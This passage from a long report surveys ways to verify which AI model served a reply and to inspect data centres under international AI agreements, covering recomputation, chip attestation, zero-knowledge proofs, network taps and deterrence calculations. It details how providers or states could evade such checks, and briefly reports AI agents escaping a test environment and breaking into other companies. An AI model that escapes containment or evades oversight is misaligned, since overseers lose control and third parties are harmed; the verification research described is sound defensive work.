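- a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0;
- the wrong seed.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. For the two smaller models, the checker could reliably detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed after 100–500 tokens, and the lower-precision cache after 1,000–5,000. The researchers judged the method by how well it separated honest from faulty batches while keeping false alarms below 1%.

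Qwen3-30B-A3B was noisier. With several kinds of chip in the honest group, the standard score still caught the larger faults within a few thousand tokens. It missed the temperature change and a simulated bug that, 1% of the time, made the software choose at random between the two most likely tokens. Using the same chips and software as the provider solved the problem, and so did an averaging method that gives more weight to rare, large shortfalls.

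One honest set-up used serving software from Hugging Face, a platform for open models. On this model, its output differed from the reference about as much as the lower-precision cache's did, so the researchers left it out of the main honest group. This was reasonable, but it shows that detection rates depend partly on which differences the tester chooses to tolerate. A regulator would have to decide this before accusing anyone.

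The seed makes the method hard to evade. Without it, a checker can still measure how probable the provider's tokens are on average, but needs five to ten times as many samples to detect some faults. A provider can also defeat this check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average comes out right. In the experiments, this made the average almost useless for detecting the compression, but Token-DiFR still detected it.

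The evidence builds up slowly, so each check covers a batch of answers. A check that requires 5,000 tokens needs about ten answers of 500 tokens each, and it may not detect that the provider swapped the model for just one of them.

### What activation fingerprints leave out

A checker can get a faster result by comparing activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates for each token. These change when someone compresses the model, even if the chosen word stays the same. TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues published in 2025, uses a hash that gives similar inputs similar outputs, because even the slightest rounding difference would completely change an ordinary hash. The method compactly encodes the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. The checker then runs the model on the same text and compares its activations with the encoded ones.

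*DiFR* proposes a simpler fingerprint, called Activation-DiFR. The provider and checker use a shared seed to generate a random projection, which reduces thousands of activations to a few numbers while roughly preserving the distances between them. This method needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, while the text-based version needed about 300. In the hardest test, which paired a noisy model with mismatched chips, the fingerprints took 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy that TOPLOC reached with 32. The paper also criticises TOPLOC for using one threshold for all models, which makes it miss changes as small as compression.

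A larger gap is that both kinds of fingerprint show only that the advertised model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model, run the finished text through the advertised one, and send genuine fingerprints.

The researchers argue that this would defeat the purpose, because the provider would still have to run the expensive model. That seems too strong, given their own figures for how much faster a model processes finished text than it generates new text. If an honest answer costs 100 units and the cheap model's answer costs 10, processing that answer with the expensive model costs another 20–33, so a cheating provider spends 30–43 units instead of 100. Token-DiFR would catch this, because the cheap model's words would not match the seed. The researchers recommend using both methods where a mistake would be serious.

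All of this requires the model's weights. Customers can already check companies that host open models by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token, so no seed is needed. The researchers checked several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way. But a dishonest host could use the advertised model only for requests at temperature zero. To check normal traffic, customers need to know how the host picks tokens and be able to set the seed. The popular program vLLM allows this. The researchers have not tested speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

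For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can reproduce the answer. Developers have their own reasons to do this, since it could reveal bugs or tampering by an employee. The public would benefit only if an independent body could run the check too.

### A signature from the chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) could give customers evidence of which model produced each answer without showing them the weights. In a well-designed system, the provider loads its serving program into the protected part of the processor, and the chip hashes the program. The program then hashes the weights as it loads them and creates a signing key that never leaves the environment. The chip signs a statement containing the program's hash and the public half of the key. The program then signs each answer together with the customer's request and the hash of the weights.

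The customer can check the chip maker's signature, confirm that an auditor has approved the program, and compare the hash of the weights with the one in a safety report. Software can do these checks instantly. The model can use its normal arithmetic and random sampling.

How much the signature proves depends on the program that produces it. Many attestations cover the software that starts the machine but not the model file it loads later, so they would remain valid if the provider changed the weights. A signature also cannot cover hidden instructions or safety filters that run outside the protected environment. If a router sends some requests to an unprotected server, those answers will have no signature, so customers must treat an unsigned answer as a failure.

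Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that customers have to trust the chip maker's firmware as well as its keys, and also the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Most businesses would still be better off trusting the chip maker than the provider, since a chip maker has little reason to help a hosting company save money by cheating customers. The assurance is much weaker between states, because a government could physically attack the chip or influence its manufacturer.

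Few customers can use any of this yet. None of the four vendors in Ansari's May survey offered it through an ordinary model interface, and the Gemini pilot was a special arrangement. Anthropic has described Confidential Inference, a set of tools for verifying that servers are trustworthy before they receive data they can decrypt. Its stated purposes are to protect Claude's weights from theft and to prove that users' data stays private. Both purposes concern who can read the data, and a system can achieve them without showing a customer which model replied.

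### FlashProve, from commitment to check

*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants thought proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Anthropic had promised to build a prototype, and on November 2, 2026 it released one, FlashProve, which it developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a possible tool for consumer products, for internal security, and for verifying that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

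FlashProve produces a zkSNARK, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements, which fit into four steps:

1. **Commitment.** The provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. The customer downloads 6.5 megabytes once. The provider has to repeat this step after about 16 million requests.
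2. **Reply.** The provider answers the request. It does not have to prove anything yet, so the customer need not wait.
3. **Proof.** Later, a single H100 graphics chip with 24 processor cores proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes.
4. **Check.** The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply. This takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one, and needs no graphics chip.

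The speed depends on proving many requests together. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request. A full-length request takes about 9 seconds of chip time in a batch and about 59 seconds alone. The software also saves work by handling only the roughly 17 billion parameters that Maverick uses for each token. It loads the weights from the computer's main memory a few layers at a time, so one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough.

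An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve takes about nine seconds, which makes it more than 5,000 times as fast if the hardware was comparable. The start-up Attestable reports 53–77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code. Its system handles up to 16,000 tokens at a time, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In May, Ansari put zero-knowledge proofs of inference in a category that might need five to ten years of research. Judged on speed alone, that estimate now looks too pessimistic.

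### What a FlashProve proof does not cover

The main problem is that FlashProve's proofs cover a slightly different model from the one a provider would normally run. The proven version of Maverick has 4-bit weights, calculates in whole numbers and always picks the most likely token. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic and usually pick tokens with some randomness.

The developers took 192 replies from conventional floating-point inference and compared each token with the whole-number model's first choice. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of the replies matched at every position, so an honest provider could not prove its ordinary replies under the strict rule. Even rare disagreements make a full match unlikely in a long reply. If the two versions agreed on 99% of tokens, independently at each position, a 500-token reply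 would match throughout only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the time.

A provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to its customers, who would then have to accept compressed weights and no random sampling. Alternatively, FlashProve has a looser rule that lets tokens differ from the model's top-ranked token within set limits. A proof under that rule shows that the reply is fairly plausible under the committed model, but not how the provider generated it. A smaller model trained to imitate the large one might well produce plausible replies too.

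FlashProve also handles only mixture-of-experts models and only 1,024 tokens of context, less than two pages of text. It hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture. Infobae reports that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights, a risk the developers left for future work.

Customers also have to check how much of a reply a proof covers, because a valid proof for one part does not verify the rest. In the main benchmark, proofs covered one generated token per request. Proving every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the speed, so there is little reason to prove fewer. The commitment must come from someone other than the provider, such as the laboratory that tested the model. Otherwise a provider could commit to the cheap model, call it the expensive one, and produce a valid proof for every answer.

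FlashProve is a prototype on the seven-level scale, and its code needs more work before anyone relies on it. The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol secure and to write a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier for everyday use is written in C++ and has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Help Net Security also reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone has to read the Lean statements to find out. The repository describes the software as an unmaintained research artifact, and Ticong notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to build it into its commercial services.

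### Proving ordinary replies

Later in November, Song, an independent researcher, published a design that works with the provider's normal software unchanged. While the model writes its reply, the system records intermediate results. The provider commits to the recording and proves that a random sample of small blocks of the calculation is correct. Each block starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors cannot build up from one block to the next, and the proof can allow for the rounding in a single step. In about 3.8 million calibration checks on five models, no honest result fell outside this allowance. The proofs can also cover hidden instructions and hidden reasoning, which FlashProve's users would have to trust or verify separately.

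The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation in a category, or replace just under half the generated tokens, and pass every time. Song argues that the usual ways to save money corrupt far more than half of a response. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong. Limiting the bad share to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof would take 6.6 times as much work.

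Speed is a bigger obstacle. Song's fastest complete system took 450 seconds of graphics-chip time to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a six-hundredth the size of Maverick. The mathematical argument that this version leaks nothing about the model is also unfinished. The design is a plausible way to prove what providers run, but it has not yet been shown to work on a model of commercial size.

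### The cost of proving one reply in 1,000

FlashProve needs about 72 times as much graphics-chip time as the ordinary program vLLM, and about 94 times at the heaviest load the developers tested. No provider would pay that for every reply. But if it proves one reply in 1,000, the added cost is

72 ÷ 1,000 = 0.072

or about 7% more chip time. At 94 times, it is about 9%.

Even this estimate may be too high. Both Ticong and Song say the comparison is with prompt processing, in which vLLM reads existing text. Writing new text takes more chip time per token. If it takes three to five times as much, as the figures in *DiFR* suggest, the overhead for replies that are mostly new text is closer to 14–24 times, and proving one reply in 1,000 adds 1.4–2.4%.

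If a service sent 10 million replies a day, each short enough for FlashProve, proving 10,000 of them would take about 26 hours on one H100, so proving that many every day would require slightly more than one chip. The proofs would fill 188 gigabytes a day. A verifier with a 24-thread processor could check a day's proofs in about two and a half hours by running 24 single-threaded checks at once, if it had enough memory.

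If the provider substituted the model in only 0.1% of its replies, 10,000 random proofs would almost certainly expose at least one substitution. An individual customer gets much less protection. Someone who receives 1,000 replies can expect one proof, so if 10% of those replies came from the wrong model, the chance of detecting it is only about 10%. Customers would have to pool their results, and a provider that cheated just one of them might still go undetected. An evaluator or a hospital with special reason to worry should be able to demand more proofs for its own traffic.

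### Why the provider must commit before the draw

These calculations assume that the provider cannot tell which replies it will have to prove. If customers had to request a proof along with the answer, a dishonest provider could send those requests to the real model and all the others to a cheaper one, and every proof would still be valid. A host that behaves well only at temperature zero exploits the same weakness.

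As with training checkpoints, the provider should therefore commit to its replies before anyone draws the sample. A daily Merkle root would be enough if it covered every request and reply and the model the provider says it used for each. A random number from a source outside the provider's control, such as a public lottery, would then determine which replies are selected. By then, the provider would already have sent the replies and could no longer change its record.

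If the provider committed after the draw instead, it could run the selected requests through the real model, then record and prove the new answers. A customer who had kept the original reply could expose the switch, but an inspector with only the provider's records could not. Customers also need to check occasionally that their own replies are under the published root, because a provider could leave out replies that didn't come from the real model. A missing proof has to count as a violation. That rule would be unfair with FlashProve at present, because floating-point replies from an honest provider usually fail its strict test.

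The same order matters within a single reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider first commits to a record of the calculation with a Merkle tree, then reveals randomly chosen paths through it. On models as large as Llama-2-7B, this cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds, but it doesn't give the certainty of a full proof.

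Some systems do without a lottery by calculating the draw from a hash of the commitment. The provider cannot predict the draw, but it can change an irrelevant detail to get a new hash and a new draw, and repeat this until the draw misses every false block. If half the blocks are false and the system draws 20, a single attempt succeeds only about once in a million, but a computer can make a million attempts quickly. Song's design therefore uses 105 draws in each of three categories, which keeps the chance of success below one in a trillion even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. With an outside random number and a less strict target, 51 draws per category are enough.

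### The four routes compared

| Route | What the provider must do | What the checker needs | What a pass shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only audit | Nothing | A genuine copy or trusted service for comparison | The service's answers look like the advertised model's | A provider can recognise or imitate the test, and may divert too few requests to notice |
| Recomputation | Disclose its seeds and sampling method; for activation checks, also save fingerprints | The weights and the full input | A batch of answers fits the advertised model and settings | Outsiders cannot check a closed model unless they get the weights |
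| Attested hardware | Run the model in a TEE and sign each answer | The chip maker's public key, an approved program and the expected hash | An approved program signed this answer using the committed weights | Trust in the chip, and anything that happens outside it |
| Cryptographic proof (FlashProve) | Commit to the weights, then spend 72–94 times the chip time of prompt processing on each proof | An independently vouched-for commitment and an ordinary processor | The committed whole-number model would choose the tokens the proof covers | Ordinary replies rarely match, and the software is a research prototype |

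## Can rivals inspect a data centre without learning its secrets?

Most methods for checking an AI model's answers rely on a party that both sides accept, such as a chip maker or a laboratory that holds the weights. The United States and China may have no such party. Each would suspect that something was hidden in the other's chips and software, and that the other's inspectors were spying.

Ordinary inspections would not help much. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. But a tool that reads everything in a data centre could also copy model weights, private conversations and military work. An article in Lawfare describes the ideal solution, in which one country runs an agreed program on its own secret data and the other can be sure that the result is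 genuine without seeing anything else.

### The call for pacing tools

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures by the next day. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

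thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. By one count that thezvi quotes, the signatories made up only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they included many senior researchers.

The timing probably helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Sam Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), one of the researchers' main worries was that AI systems might help build their own successors while pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

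In September the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed that they notify each other of certain AI-related security incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. On November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examined how the two countries could turn their goals into claims that each can check. The researchers discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways to do verification research that both countries would trust. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. The paper may help negotiators, but it does not commit either government to anything.

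### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, which they define as using thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Gives the most detailed view of what the chips do | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
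| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate the total computation, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Some versions fit existing chips | Needs separate trusted computers and many new sensors |
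| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a confidential channel | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | May not need the other side's cooperation | Third parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

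Baker and colleagues think a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, but a combination would be stronger, because anyone hiding a training run would have to evade the instruments and also keep every engineer involved from talking. The last three layers need little new technology, so states could use them first. These layers are likely to work worst where a government can easily punish informants, and Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from the state.

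### How soon could it work?

Two surveys estimate when such methods could be ready. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can easily spread training across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. Under these assumptions, they conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, but not today. States can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

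Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install some devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to design them, persuade rivals that they contain nothing hidden, and then sell enough of the new chips to matter. The estimate of several months does not cover a complete system. Harack and colleagues write that the difficulty, cost and time of committing to network traffic on a large scale are still unclear. Their scheme also needs a neutral data centre that the rivals build and guard together, where neither can see the data.

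In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate dozens of measures. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. The times include design and introduction.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A register of AI chips, their owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
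| Satellite images of data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Locating chips by timing their replies | High | 2–4 years |
| Trusted execution environments | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Enclosures that destroy a chip if someone tampers with it | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure add-on processors that check and control a chip's work | Medium | 2–5 years |

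Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings. They also assume as much political will as the United States had after the September 11 attacks, an assumption they call very optimistic. The general pattern is still useful. States could soon find out where most chips are, but learning what the chips are doing would take much longer.

If the technology is not ready, inspectors with more access can often substitute for it. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips that writes 100,000 tokens per second, at four bytes each, needs to send out only 0.4 megabytes per second. At that speed, the group would take 58 days to share one full training update for a model with a trillion weights, which is two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Inspectors could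 therefore allow inference but make ordinary training across many groups impractical, without seeing any code or data. The limit will become less effective as developers find ways to train with less communication.

### Following one request through an inspection

Cankaya's working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could check individual requests. Suppose a customer asks a Chinese company's model to translate a contract, and American inspectors want to confirm that an approved model produced the translation.

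1. **Capture.** The request enters a group of a few hundred chips through a monitored cable, and the translation leaves the same way. A network tap receives a copy of everything on the cable. It hashes the data in small batches without knowing which parts belong to the translation.
2. **Commitment.** Only the hashes leave the building. Both countries receive identical copies, and the company recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The company keeps the original data and a list of what it says each stretch of traffic contained.
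3. **Challenge.** Weeks later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the choice happens to include the translation. They send it through a one-way link to an isolated room inside the data centre.
4. **Evidence.** The company supplies the stored traffic to the computers in that room, along with the weights and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.
5. **Re-run.** Computers belonging to each side check the traffic against the hashes, reconstruct the request and run the model again. They also check whether the model was on the approved list and whether the customer used it for a banned purpose.
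6. **Verdict.** If all the computers agree, the room releases a short result to both countries. Otherwise it releases nothing, and the two sides investigate.

The inspectors learn that this piece of traffic complied with the rules, but not what the contract said. The company fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data does not match the hash. If the new translation differs from the recorded one, the company may have lied or something may have gone wrong, so the two sides have to find out which.

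According to Cankaya, the re-run can be exact even on different hardware if the company records everything that affects rounding, including the batch size and how it split the model across chips. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya has demonstrated such a re-run on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using software that was not designed for speed.

To keep the tap from leaking secrets through the timing or brightness of its signals, the company receives the hashes on its own equipment and sends them on in batches or at random times. The tap gets a copy of what the company sent, so the American side can check that the company didn't change the hashes.

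Inspectors would need to check relatively few requests. If 3,000 random checks find no violations, they can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of requests broke the rules, whatever the size of the data centre. But in Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be 17 million requests a day. Treaty negotiators would have to decide how much hidden work is too much, which Cankaya leaves open.

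The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so inspectors only have to tap the group's connection to the outside. Training may link all the chips in a data centre. Inspectors would then have to put the monitored boundary around all of them or tap the much faster networks inside.

It also requires that no significant amount of data leave by another route, such as radio signals or power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a model as large as DeepSeek's V4 would take about 800 years. But the same leak could carry about 125 characters of text every second, which is faster than most people read, so a state might use it to get secret answers from a model.

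Network traffic does not show what is already in a machine's memory. To check this, inspectors could optionally fill the memory and disks with random data, then ask for random pieces of it and time the replies. A server that had kept a secret model would not have room for all the random data and would have to fetch some of it from elsewhere, which would slow its replies. Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole group of chips this way would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the disks.

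### Why rivals do not need a chip they both trust

The inspection would be simpler if the two countries could agree on one secure processor, but Cankaya recommends that researchers mostly stop trying to make one. Other researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a processor without adding parts or changing its layout, and even an electron microscope would have trouble detecting the sabotage. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust but, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

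Cankaya would instead put at least three sets of computers in the isolated room, one trusted by each country and one by a third party. The sets would come from different suppliers and run different software, but they would receive the same data and should produce the same verdict.

Suppose the company used a forbidden model for the translation. A rigged Chinese computer might approve the request anyway, but the American one would report a violation, and the disagreement would start an investigation. Suppose instead that the company did nothing wrong, but the American computer is rigged to leak part of the contract by hiding it in its report. That report would differ from the Chinese computer's, so nothing would leave the room. Each country therefore needs to trust only its own computer.

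Both countries have to trust the parts that direct the data, which are simple optical components that cannot compute anything. For example, a splitter that copies a signal can be two glass fibres fused together. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, or replace it at short notice and take the original to a laboratory.

Re-running a large model requires fast AI chips, which are too complex to check thoroughly. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer supervise each set of fast chips. It gives the chips the customer's request but not the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot fake a match. The simple computer then compares the two answers itself. This also makes independence easier to achieve, since few companies make advanced AI chips but many can make simple processors.

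A computer could still be set up to leak information by disagreeing, because each disagreement can convey one bit. If the two sides allow ten unexplained disagreements a year, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take more than 25 years. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on a limit for unexplained disagreements.

This approach requires trusting buildings and guards instead of chips. The two sides would have to monitor everyone who enters and what they touch, inspect random components, and check for suspicious radio or sound signals. The United States would also have to keep its own computers secure inside a Chinese data centre. A shared site, as Harack and colleagues propose, would mean fewer rooms to guard, but secret data would have to leave the data centre to reach it.

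### When cheating is too risky

No inspection system will catch every violation, but it may not need to. The rule for deterring false training records, which Cankaya takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, applies here too. A cheat who wants to stay hidden has no reason to go ahead when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Suppose a state values a year of secret AI work at 50, and exposure would cost it 200 because its rivals would impose sanctions and resume their own programmes. The state hides the work in one request out of every 10,000. Inspectors check 3,000 random requests a month, or 36,000 a year. The chance that they select at least one of the forbidden requests is

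1 − 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

The expected cost of cheating is 0.97 × 200 = 194, well above the gain of 50, so the state should comply.

Suppose that hardware faults also cause one in 10,000 honest requests to fail. Over a year, even an honest state has a 97% chance of at least one alarm, while a cheating state has a 99.9% chance. If the other side treats any alarm as proof of a violation, complying reduces the risk of punishment by less than three percentage points. That reduction is worth only about 5, so the state would do better to cheat, because it would almost certainly be punished either way.

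Accepting every claim of a hardware fault would be no better, since then nobody would ever be punished. Deterrence depends on the difference between a cheat's chance of punishment and an honest state's. Investigations can restore that difference. Because the company has committed to its records, investigators can re-run a failed request on other machines and demand the records around it. If these checks dismissed 99% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, an honest state's risk would fall to about 3.5% and a cheat's would stay at about 97%. Complying would then be worth about 188.

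These figures are easier to make up than to measure. Nobody knows how often a full system would raise false alarms. A state could also practise on a copy of the equipment and cheat only when confident it would succeed. The penalty for being caught depends on whether other countries would impose it.

### The first pilots

Two companies are testing how parts of such a system work in practice. One of them, Amodo, is running a recomputation pilot that combines network taps with the replay method from *DiFR* on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot should give some idea of how well replay works with traffic captured from a cable, rather than with answers researchers have saved. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wiping.

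Lucid Computing is concentrating on independent testing. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to add monitoring equipment to two servers, with 16 H100 chips in all, at a government-funded research institute. The servers will continue their normal work during the tests. Lucid wants to verify three kinds of claim:

- where the chips are;
- what they are doing, by comparing a signed list of jobs with power and network measurements;
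- which model they have loaded, using attestation from trusted execution environments.

A separate computer inside the cluster will compare these signals with the list of jobs and issue a signed receipt. The institute's security testers will try to defeat the system, and Lucid will not see their test plan in advance. The two organisations must agree on publication rules before testing starts, and they will publish failures as well as successes.

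Lucid has set targets for the project, which should take 18 months. The system must detect if someone moves the chips without permission or if network traffic exceeds an approved level. It must estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10%. Lucid must also fix every serious vulnerability the testers find.

These are good conditions for a test, particularly the promise to publish failures. But the 10% target would be far too loose for a large data centre. On 16 chips, a 10% error is fewer than two chips. If the estimate were consistently 10% too low across 100,000 chips, the work of 10,000 could go unnoticed. That is over 100 times the computing power in Shavit's PaLM example, which needed 82 H100s for a year. Power measurements can help confirm other evidence, but they are too imprecise to rely on alone.

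Lucid's first version also records less than Cankaya's design would. It commits to measurements of network traffic but not to the contents, so inspectors could not use that record to reconstruct and re-run a customer's request, though Lucid plans to develop this kind of recomputation too. The first version also relies partly on security features inside commercial chips, which Cankaya expects rival states to distrust. Success would therefore matter most to companies and friendly governments, and Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty.

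Both companies have described plans rather than results, although Amodo has begun early experiments on memory wiping. Amodo's status report on the field, which Lucid summarises, describes significant progress on the basic algorithms and much less on nearly everything needed to use them. It lists four areas as not on track: the security of the computers that re-run the work, the reporting of results, checks that technicians have installed taps correctly, and physical security and audits. Independent testers had not yet started trying to defeat recomputation.

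### Data centres nobody has declared

Inspectors cannot tap a data centre they do not know about. Scher and Thiergart think governments should track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret sites. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas it is hard to tell an AI data centre from other kinds, or even from other industrial buildings, in satellite images. Electricity use may not reveal a site either. By their figures, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. A site that uses less than 10 megawatts could still run more than 7,000 H100s.

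Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore base their proposed agreement between the United States, China and other countries on tracking AI chips. Harack and colleagues would also have each country's intelligence services check whether the other country's declarations are complete.

Even a small amount of undeclared computing power could matter a great deal. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation can go into having the model attempt tasks, which looks like ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer that openly uses 95% of its chips for these attempts and secretly uses the other 5% to calculate the training updates. Training might continue almost as efficiently as before. The developer would have to keep sending new weights to the monitored chips, and some of those chips' answers would not match the declared model's.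 The paper concludes that a developer could probably work around these obstacles because current prototypes for checking inference tolerate so much error.

Stricter limits on connections would help. Loading new weights for a model the size of DeepSeek's V4 over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take about seven hours, which would greatly slow training that updates the model every few minutes. Finding more of the hidden chips would help too. Plan A expects 98.5% of existing chips to be located. If this is right, the remaining 1.5% would be less than a third of what this strategy uses.

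### From 16 chips to 100,000

A large data centre may have more than 6,000 times as many chips as Lucid's testbed. Lucid calls scaling to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem, and expects the hardest parts to be the number of monitoring devices and the need to confirm that technicians have installed each one correctly.

Lucid's design puts a control module in every server, so 100,000 chips in servers of eight would need 12,500 modules. Cankaya's needs roughly one tap for every few hundred chips. With 256 chips in a group, that would be about 390 taps, or a few times as many devices if each tap contains separate ones from different makers. Needing fewer devices is a significant advantage for Cankaya's design, at least for inference, but only if the taps and the barriers around each group work as intended, and nobody has yet built the complete system.

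More devices would also mean more false alarms. If each of 12,500 modules raised one false alarm every ten years, inspectors would have to investigate 1,250 a year, or more than three a day. With 390 equally reliable taps, there would be 39 a year.

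## Which published specifications are in use?

Inspectors and the organizations they inspect have to agree on what a record should contain and how to check it, whether the inspectors work for a rival state or a cautious customer. In 2026 companies and individuals published many specifications for this, often calling them standards, but the technical ones have few known users. The documents that auditors and regulators already rely on mostly describe how to manage AI and seldom require technical proof.

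### How a document becomes a standard

Anyone can publish a specification online and call it a standard, or submit an internet draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. A draft such as *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) appears on the IETF's site without its endorsement. The draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it, and according to a notice at the front, it should be cited only as work in progress.

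A draft normally needs a working group to adopt it before it can go further, and the group may not exist yet. Minutes from the IETF (2026) record a July poll on whether to form one for AI agent protocols. Participants favoured forming it by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. The result was not binding until people confirmed it on a mailing list.

Other bodies have similar requirements. At the OpenID Foundation (2024), which develops specifications for proving identity online, a working group must first reach consensus on a specification. The public then has 60 days to comment, and at least half of the members who vote must approve it. The foundation's work on identity assurance became ISO's *Information technology — OpenID identity assurance 1.0 — Part 2* (2026) in May.

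In Europe, national members comment on a draft standard during an "enquiry" and normally hold a formal vote later. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes an extra stage for standards that support the EU's AI Act. The Commission checks whether the finished standard reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirement.

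### What one OVERT receipt can prove

The company GLACIS published OVERT 1.0 (*Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust*, 2026) on March 25, 2026. It is meant to let outsiders confirm that an organisation's controls on an AI system ran, without seeing anyone's prompts or replies. In *We Couldn't Ship Our Own AI*, GLACIS's chief executive, Braidwood (2026), traces the idea to a therapy app that worked well in short demonstrations. In conversations of up to fifty turns, however, the model gradually stopped challenging users' distorted thinking. Braidwood could not prove that the app was safe on turn 47 and did not release it.

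OVERT's basic piece of evidence is a signed receipt. GLACIS's *An open receipt format for runtime assurance proof* (2026) includes a specimen in the format of version 1.1, which came out on June 11. It uses invented data about a health organisation whose AI drafts clinical notes. The receipt contains:

- the organisation, the task, the name of the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the time, 09:14:02 on June 11;
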